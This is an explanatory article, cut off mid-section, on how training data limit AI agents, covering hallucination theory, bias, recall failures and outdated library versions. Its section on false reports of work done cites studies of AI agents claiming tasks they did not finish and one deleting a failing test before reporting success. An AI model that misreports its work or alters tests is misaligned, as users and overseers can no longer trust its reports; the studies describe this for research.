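# How training data limit AI agents: bias, hallucination and what can be done about them

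## What does an AI agent take from its training data?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over many steps, for instance by searching the web, editing files or filling in forms. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Companies and private users now run agents for research, software work, customer service and online shopping. The training text influences much of what an agent does, including which products it can name, which facts it can state without looking them up, and which option it favours when nothing else decides. If the text is thin, lopsided or wrong on some subject, the agent's choices there tend to be worse. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a broken tool or a badly designed reward, which better training data would not fix.

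### How developers train a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. The model then learns to imitate the collected text in a stage called pretraining. The training program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual word more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

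After pretraining, a model no longer has access to its training data. Its weights retain some sentences nearly word for word, but they retain most facts only as a tendency to continue a sentence one way rather than another. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The quality of that knowledge depends heavily on coverage, meaning how much the training data contain about a subject, group, place or period. A multinational glove manufacturer may appear on many thousands of web pages, and a family wholesaler in a provincial town on five. Coverage also runs out at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence predates December 2025, notes that models tend to perform worse in languages with less text in the training data.

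In post-training, developers train the model further to shape how it answers and acts. They may give it example answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Post-training affects the model's skill, but also how certain its answers sound, whether it responds with a question, and when it reports a task as finished. An agent's habits can therefore come from the text the model imitated or from later rewards, and it is often hard to tell which from the outside.

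### The agent loop

At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A tool is any function that the surrounding program can run for the model, such as a web search or a command that opens a file.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, works. The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The program sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds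 of times before the model returns a final message, which ends the turn. The full record of thoughts, tool calls and results on one task is called the trajectory.

The prompt can't outgrow the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which the model uses from then on.

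Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a goal *g* and a belief state *b*ₜ, its working picture of the situation. From these it forms a plan, *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*), and turns the plan into an action, *a*ₜ = *E*(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ). The action moves the environment from its true state *s*ₜ to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. The agent then receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, which covers only part of the new state, updates its memory and belief state, and repeats the loop. Because the agent plans from *b*ₜ but the outcome depends on *s*ₜ, any difference between them can lead to a wrong action. Before the first tool call, the belief state can come only from the prompt and the weights, so training supplies whatever the prompt leaves out.

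### An order for a small clinic

Suppose a clinic with three doctors asks an agent to reorder forty boxes of nitrile examination gloves for under 400 dollars, delivered by Friday. The clinic has given the agent a one-page purchasing policy, last month's stock list, a web search tool and a tool that submits order forms. The agent searches, compares a few offers, chooses a supplier, submits the form and writes back that the gloves are on their way.

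An agent's decisions draw on parametric knowledge (what the model's weights store from training), on the instructions and documents in its context, and on tool results. When an agent orders nitrile gloves with a limit of 400 dollars, the limit comes from the request and the price per box comes from the search tool. The fact that nitrile gloves suit people with a latex allergy comes from the weights, unless it was written in the policy or the agent looked it up. The agent can present all of this in its closing message without distinguishing what it read from what it recalled.

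Training data first affect an agent's choice of supplier when it writes a search query, before it has seen any offers. If the query names suppliers that the model recalls, a wholesaler that the training data rarely mention may never enter the comparison, even if it is cheaper and nearby. A query without supplier names helps, but the model still picks which results to open.

An agent also takes facts from its training data that it doesn't check. For example, it may pass over a supplier because its model learned from a web page that the firm does not deliver overnight. That may have been true when the page was written but could now be out of date.

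Training can also determine how a model breaks ties. Suppose two suppliers offer the same price and delivery date, and the purchasing policy has no rule for that case. The model must still name one. If nothing in the prompt favors either supplier, the choice depends on whatever preference training left in the weights, which may be only a tendency to write one name more often than the other.

Blank fields are easier to overlook. The order form has a field for glove size, but the stock list does not give one. "Medium" is a likely word there, so the model may well fill it in, and the clinic finds out about the guess when the boxes arrive. In each of these cases, the agent could have relied on something other than its training data, such as a search for the delivery terms, a written rule for ties, or a question to the clinic about sizes. Training data matter most when nobody has given the agent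 the information or rules it needs and it does not look for them.

### When the sources disagree

An agent may recall one delivery time and find another on a supplier's website, and no fixed rule determines which it will use. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions and secretly altered the search results. When they substituted a wrong but plausible answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor for the current one, the models used it in their final answers 68.0% of the time on average. This is not necessarily a fault, since search tools are meant to supply what a model doesn't know. But the models still used the wrong result 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly at least twice in three attempts without any tool. Knowledge from training did have some influence, since the models used absurd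 substitutes, such as the number 11 as the chancellor's name, in only 12.6% of cases.

A model's training can also interfere with its use of new information. In the experiments of *Task Matters* (2025), models told to rely on a given text still did worse on every kind of task that required knowledge when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. This result is compatible with the earlier one if much depends on the task and on how the conflicting information reaches the model. As *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out, users cannot anticipate whether a model will follow its memory or the tool, and either one may be wrong.

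### Bias

Data bias is a systematic difference between what the training data contain and the facts or standard that a task calls for. Scattered typing errors are not bias in this sense, because they don't skew the data in any particular direction. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites earlier research in which models, even when working in Arabic, favoured Western items such as ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne over ones that suited the culture. The models completed the text with what was common in their data, much as the clinic's agent completed the size field.

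People use "bias" in two senses and often switch between them when arguing about AI. In the statistical sense, bias is a skew, such as data that contain far more about one supplier than its market share warrants. In the moral sense, it is unfair treatment of people, such as an agent rating two equally good suppliers differently because one owner's name sounds foreign. A skew can be harmless, as when the training text contains too much American spelling and the clinic gets an order note with American spelling.

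Accurate data can also lead to unfair treatment. Text may faithfully record decades in which banks or employers turned certain groups away, and a model that imitates it can repeat that pattern in new decisions. This is why the definition of data bias mentions a standard as well as facts. We can measure a skew by counting, but to call a difference in treatment unfair, someone has to say which features should affect the decision.

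### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to ordinary statistical error in pretraining and to tests that reward guessing. They asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers all looked like real catalogue entries, but each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the right title or year.

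Some hallucinations contradict the documents the model was given, and others contradict facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates the first kind with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. Similarly, if the clinic's agent writes that twelve boxes are left when the stock list shows two, anyone with the list can catch the mistake. If the agent falsely writes that a supplier holds a safety certificate, the clinic's papers won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check elsewhere. A statement can also agree with the documents and still be false, for example if the stock list is out of date.

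Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on what we check it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true, but it contradicts the passage.

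They would require anyone who measures hallucination to specify three things: the reference that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under that reference and rule. This is narrower than the everyday definition, because a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown rather than false. For an agent, the reference is often the state of its environment. In one of their examples, an agent says it will click "Submit" on a payment page, but that button does not exist and the page has one labelled "Confirm Payment" instead.

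*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in small artificial worlds where the truth is known exactly. The most capable models were nearly perfect on information they could observe directly, but they still made mistakes in remembering information and in working out what a series of events would lead to.

### False reports of work done

Agents sometimes report work that they did not do. In a test from *AgentDecept* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those, it did not tell the user.

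The problem looks milder in ordinary use, at least for the worst cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This is compatible with the earlier figure, which comes from review tasks where skipping files was tempting and counts every incomplete review that the agent failed to disclose. The 2% figure covers everyday sessions and counts only severe cases.

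Such a report may be a plain error. The agent may have lost track of what happened, perhaps after the program condensed a long history, so that its belief state includes a deletion that never took place. The report may also reflect a habit learned in post-training. If the people or programs giving rewards looked mainly at the final message, a confident claim of success would have received a higher reward than an honest admission of failure, and training would have reinforced such claims. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes this distinction for software agents. An agent that calls a function that does not exist is hallucinating, since nothing rewarded the invention, while an agent that finds a shortcut the tests wrongly accept is exploiting a gap in the checks. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behaviour is strategic.

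The output alone often cannot settle this, because the false sentence would be the same in either case. The output is also usually all the user has. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) defines deception in terms of a user who judges the task by the final report and never sees the trajectory. The trajectory can rule out some explanations. In one of Zhang's sessions, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then ticked off the conversion of the tests as complete in its report. Ignorance cannot explain that report, although the reasoning does not reveal a motive.

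In a less blatant case, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Accurate but Not Humble* that some agents with high accuracy recognised a conflict between sources while they worked, then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any remaining doubt. If the clinic's agent writes that it has placed the order, the record of the form submission will show whether it did. If the submission failed, that record is not enough to explain why the agent reported success. We need to know the reason to tell whether to look for the fault in the training text, the rewards, or the program around the model.

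## Why do models make things up where their data are thin?

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Either the model never learned the date, or it stored the date and failed to recall it when asked. The difference matters because more training text can supply a missing fact but may do little for one that the model already stores and can't recall.

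### Judging and writing

Pretraining alone can lead a model to make things up, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing writing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is true. A model that writes only true statements must in effect reject all the false ones it could have written. If the training text contains too little information to judge statements well, a model that imitates the text closely will therefore write some false ones.

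Their proof starts from a set *X* of plausible strings, such as the 365 sentences that could give Kalai's birthday. Each string is either valid (in the set *V*) or an error (in the set *E*), and |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of these sets. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the text's probability distribution, *p*, gives the strings in *E* zero probability. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, is a distribution *p̂* that approximates *p*. Its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it gives to the strings in *E*.

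Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from *p* and are valid. The other half are errors picked from *E*, each with the same chance. Nobody has to train a separate classifier, because the model's own probabilities can do the job: a string counts as valid if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly is *err*ᵢᵢᵥ. The result is

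*err* ≥ 2·*err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the facts, at a single point. If *A* is the set of all strings that the model rates above the threshold, then δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to *A* and the total the training distribution assigns to it.

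The proof handles strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, and the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid strings that the classifier rejects, and their share of the test is half their share of the training distribution. The total probability of strings below the threshold is the same under the model as under the training distribution, to within δ. At most |*V*| of these strings are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid strings account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this total. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

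Suppose a model has learned nothing about Kalai's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, is just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, so *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%. If the model had learned the date, *err*ᵢᵢᵥ would be 0 and the bound would be negative, which any error rate satisfies.

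### Why base models tend to be calibrated

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. If we multiply all the probabilities in group *A* by some factor and then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the loss at a factor of 1 is exactly *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), and the size of that slope is δ. As long as δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training that can make the adjustment will tend to do so.

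OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

To use the bound on real text, we need to estimate *err*ᵢᵢᵥ. Kalai and colleagues work it out for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, 1977, which a model can learn only from text that states it. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic, so a model can get it right from general rules without having seen that comparison.

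In the formal version, each question *c* has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training set contains *N* examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". If the training set never answers a question, it contains no information about the answer, which could just as well be drawn after training. The classifier therefore mislabels, on average, half of the test strings for that question, whatever the model has learned elsewhere. So 2·*err*ᵢᵢᵥ is at least about as large as the missing mass, which is the chance that the next example drawn would answer a question that the training set does not.

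Nobody can count the questions that are absent from a text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass from what is present. Remove one example from the training set and ask whether it would be new to someone who had read all the others. It would be new only if its question appears nowhere else. The share of such examples therefore approximates the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, *sr*: the number of questions that the training set answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

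*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

If a training set has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the sampling term is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 1.46 points. After subtracting both terms from the singleton rate, a base model must get at least 18.0% minus δ of birthdays wrong.

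The sampling term shrinks slowly, as these values for the same singleton rate and the same 364 wrong dates show:

| Examples (*N*) | Sampling term | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | −70.8% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Below about 327,000 examples the bound is negative, so it gives no information, because an error rate can't be negative. A model trained on so few examples may still invent most of the birthdays it gives, but the theorem can't guarantee that it will.

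It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so that the second term alone is 200%. Kalai and colleagues cover these questions with a separate theorem that leaves out "I don't know" as an answer. A model that must answer yes or no without any relevant information will be wrong about half the time.

The singleton rate indicates how many facts the training set lacks, not how many a model gets wrong because they appear there only once. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to the bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the birthday example. This model memorizes every answer in the training set, including the singletons, and never gets those wrong. All its errors are on birthdays that the training set lacks, where it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

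An average error rate of 20% can therefore come from a model that is right about everyone in its data and almost always wrong about everyone else. That average also holds only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A clinic that asks mostly about small local firms would see a much higher error rate.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship between facts that appear only once in training and false output. They used very simple language models that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how many records appeared only once. As the share of these records rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. A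 perfectly calibrated model would have reached a much higher rate, but the models' calibration worsened as more records appeared only once, which the bound allows for.

### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, drawn by some writers, that language models will always hallucinate. They point out that it is easy to build a system that doesn't, using a table of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. This does not contradict their theorem, because such a system has a large δ. If a system always replies "I don't know", δ equals the share of training examples that contain an answer. Such a system imitates its training text poorly, but a clinic that wants gloves doesn't need it to imitate that text well.

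Badly calibrated models can also give false answers. One that gives 1 January as every stranger's birthday is nearly always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what a model has to give up to stop hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their framework, a model that never innovates, such as the lookup table, never hallucinates, because it only repeats what someone put into it. A model that does innovate hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

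That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that true statements are rare and that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava take this assumption from Kalai and Vempala. It is reasonable for birthdays but not for subjects with patterns. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The models produced some correct answers from data published after their knowledge cutoffs, and they produced more when a larger share of the training facts were singletons. A model that could only repeat its data would have produced none of these answers, so removing all innovation would also remove useful answers.

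A working agent also uses a post-trained model rather than a base model. Post-training can make the model decline to answer more often and can improve or worsen its calibration, and the theorem does not determine the result. Tests that reward guessing, the other cause that Kalai and colleagues name, also have their effect during post-training.

### Would more data help?

More text lowers the singleton rate if it repeats facts that were rare before. Adding a million obituaries of people whom no other page mentions may even raise the rate. The model will learn more birthdays, but many of them will appear only once, which suggests that other people are still missing from the data.

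Das and Srivastava started from a result by Kalai and Vempala that became weaker as the training set grew, unless one added a further assumption. It therefore left open whether a large enough training set would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava showed, without the extra assumption, that more data alone does not remove hallucinations from a model that puts a given amount of probability on statements outside its data.

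Miao and Kearns got further by showing models as little as 5% of the training examples again, which deliberately made the models overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. This goes against the usual practice of removing duplicates from training text. However, the experiments were small, and repetition adds no new facts, so the models did not learn any records that were missing from their training data.

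Some errors don't depend on the amount of training text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model rather than poor data, partly because models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. They also mention encrypted messages, which a model can't learn to decode from any amount of ordinary text.

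Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how much the amount of text on a topic and the size of the model contribute to models making things up in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automatic system checked each reference against library catalogues and scored it from 0 to 1, based on whether details such as the title, authors and year matched a real work.

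Among 16 models of known size, the number of works on the topic and the number of weights in the model together explained 60% of the variation in scores. In a linear fit, ten times as many works on a topic was associated with a gain of about 0.08. In Meta's Llama family, ten times as many weights was associated with a gain of about 0.22. More text therefore helps, but each further gain of 0.08 requires about ten times as much. The estimate for text is rough because Smith and colleagues counted published works and could not see the training data. It is also easier to name a real reference in a large field, because more of them exist.

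### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

The strongest models have been trained on much of the public web, and few facts about well-documented subjects may still be missing from them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WikiProfile, which asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

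Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning that its weights store it. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. Four more questions test whether the model can supply the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson founded. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

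Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of the answers that could be graded were correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counted as known only if the model passed all four of the open questions without it. Calderon and colleagues ran the tests on 13 models, both with and without thinking, which here means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out an answer that it had not stored. Some of the results, as a share of all facts:

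| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini-3 and GPT-5, among the best models available at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without thinking. Larger size improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while the share it had encoded but could not recall rose.

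The smallest Gemma3 model passed the first test for only 14.3% of the facts, so most passages do not make the answer obvious, although a stronger model might infer more answers from them without having stored the facts. The size of the recall gap also depends partly on the definitions, since a model has to answer one question out of two correctly to pass the first test and four out of four to pass the second. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded when all four questions counted. When only the two questions in the original direction counted, it failed on about 17%, which is still a lot.

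Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their study, and found that rare facts were much harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

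The models also recalled fewer facts when questions were reversed. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but sometimes fail to produce the answer when asked in reverse.

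Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a reason to doubt this. They studied training methods that improve performance on reversed questions and found little sign that the trained models store a single fact they can use in either direction. The models seemed to store each direction separately. Both findings could be right. A multiple-choice question about Paterson's band includes the words "Love and Money", so a model can start from the band and check whether it leads to Paterson, which it can't do with an open question that doesn't name the band. Some apparent recall failures on reversed questions may therefore occur because the model never stored the fact in that direction.

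### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In models specially trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. With thinking, the gap between GPT-5's results in the two directions shrank from 9 points to 2. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded.

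It is odd that reasoning helps a model recall facts, since nobody needs to reason in steps to name a bassist. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes, one of which is the extra computation itself. One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model still answered 26.2% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Beyond a certain length, however, more filler made the results worse.

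The other cause is that writing down related facts makes a model more likely to produce the fact it needs. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from a model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. It regained most of the benefit of reasoning. But a model may make up some of the facts in its reasoning, and reasoning that contained an invented fact was considerably more likely to end in a wrong answer.

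*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Developers can therefore reduce factual errors without adding pretraining text.

### Missing or inaccessible?

Kalai and colleagues trace errors to facts that are absent from the training data, but Calderon and colleagues trace most of the errors they studied to facts that the model has stored. These results are compatible because the singleton theorem sets a minimum, counting only the errors that even a model with perfect memory would make on questions its data never answered. Real models make further errors on some questions that their data did answer. In Is-It-Valid terms, a recall failure means that the model gives a correct answer too little probability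 when it sees only the question. This raises *err*ᵢᵢᵥ just as a missing fact does.

The two papers also deal with different facts. The theorem averages over everything that the text might have stated, including birthdays that no web page gives. Calderon and colleagues deliberately picked facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models too. Their result of 95–98% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the world a model has stored. Even within WikiProfile, encoding failures become more common as facts get rarer. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode 0.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 5.5% of those from the least visited.

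The delivery terms of a family wholesaler lie well beyond the rare end of that scale. Even the least visited page in WikiProfile is a Wikipedia page, and other websites copy Wikipedia freely. The wholesaler has five web pages, and perhaps only one gives delivery times. Delivery terms also change over time, and Calderon and colleagues left out facts of that kind. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that larger models still fail on rare, specialised and time-dependent knowledge, and that researchers understand these failures poorly. Nobody has measured the split for facts as obscure as the wholesaler's terms, but the trend suggests that a far larger share of them is missing than of the facts in WikiProfile.

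If the terms are missing, letting the agent think for longer will probably not produce them. It may even do harm, for instance if the agent writes that regional wholesalers usually deliver the next day and then treats this as a fact about the firm in question. The guess will often be right, because delivery terms are less arbitrary than birthdays and many firms offer similar ones, but this also means that a wrong guess will look normal to the clinic.

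The clinic can't easily tell which kind of failure it faces. To run the encoding test, someone would have to give the model the first part of the wholesaler's delivery page and see whether it continued the text correctly. But anyone who has that page can read the delivery time from it or give the whole page to the agent.

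## What do outdated, false or planted documents do?

A model that has stored a wholesaler's delivery page perfectly can still give a clinic the wrong delivery time if the page was wrong or has since changed. More text does not necessarily help, and old copies of the same page make the wrong answer more likely. The theorem in the last section assumed error-free training text. Real text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be even higher.

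A document can mislead a model because it is out of date, it repeats a common mistake, someone planted it to influence models, or another model wrote it and left things out.

### Old pages outnumber new ones

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, list release dates and knowledge cutoffs for ten models. These five were new in early 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release | Knowledge cutoff | Gap |
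|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | August 2025 | 7 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | May 2025 | 9 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | January 2025 | 13 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | February 2026 | January 2026 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | April 2024 | 21 months |

The last two developers do not publish a cutoff, so Wang and colleagues asked the models, whose answers may be wrong. Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

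Most of what a model learned about a subject may be much older than the model's stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version.

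The RedPajama models had a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in their training data, but they best matched versions from around 2019. The developers of one Falcon model left wikipedia.org out of its training data, but the model still matched versions from around January 2020 because the data included copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons why training data contains outdated text. Developers get much of their text from web crawls, which are automatic collections of pages, and a 2023 crawl still contains many pages with text from earlier years. The programs that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ by a few words, so many old versions of an article can remain alongside the newest one.

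Cheng and colleagues published their results in 2024, but Wang and colleagues found a similar delay when models from 2026 wrote software. Programmers rely on libraries, packages of ready-made code that their makers update in numbered versions. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and told them to note which version of each library their code needed. The median version each model named was 9 to 31 months older than that model's knowledge cutoff. The 31-month figure is for Qwen3.5-397B, whose cutoff is uncertain. For GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, the delay was about 16 months, and the median version was almost two years old when the model came out.

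Wang and colleagues suggest that a version released years before the cutoff has had time to appear in far more manuals and projects than a recent one. The models' choices were also very uniform. The requests library has more than 50 published versions, but the models chose the same one 75% of the time.

Old versions often have security flaws that later versions fix. In 46.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.4's code used at least one library version with a publicly known flaw. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. Across the ten models, 72–91% of the flaws were public before the model's cutoff, so a later cutoff alone would not have prevented most of them.

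Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws barely helped. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When Wang and colleagues put a list of the safest versions in the prompt, the rates fell to 10.9% and 15.0%.

Library makers also withdraw functions, but old code that calls them stays online. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of calls to functions marked for removal. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that training data can therefore mix old and new usage, and that a model may keep recommending the old.

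Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 mostly older models on 270 library changes. In one, the makers of SciPy removed its histogram function and referred users to NumPy's. When the prompt included a short description of the change, 74.64% of the code examples adopted it at least partly, but only 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Among the examples that did not adopt the change, only 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the new one.

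### Mistakes that many pages repeat

A model can partly filter out errors if they differ from page to page. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total for all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

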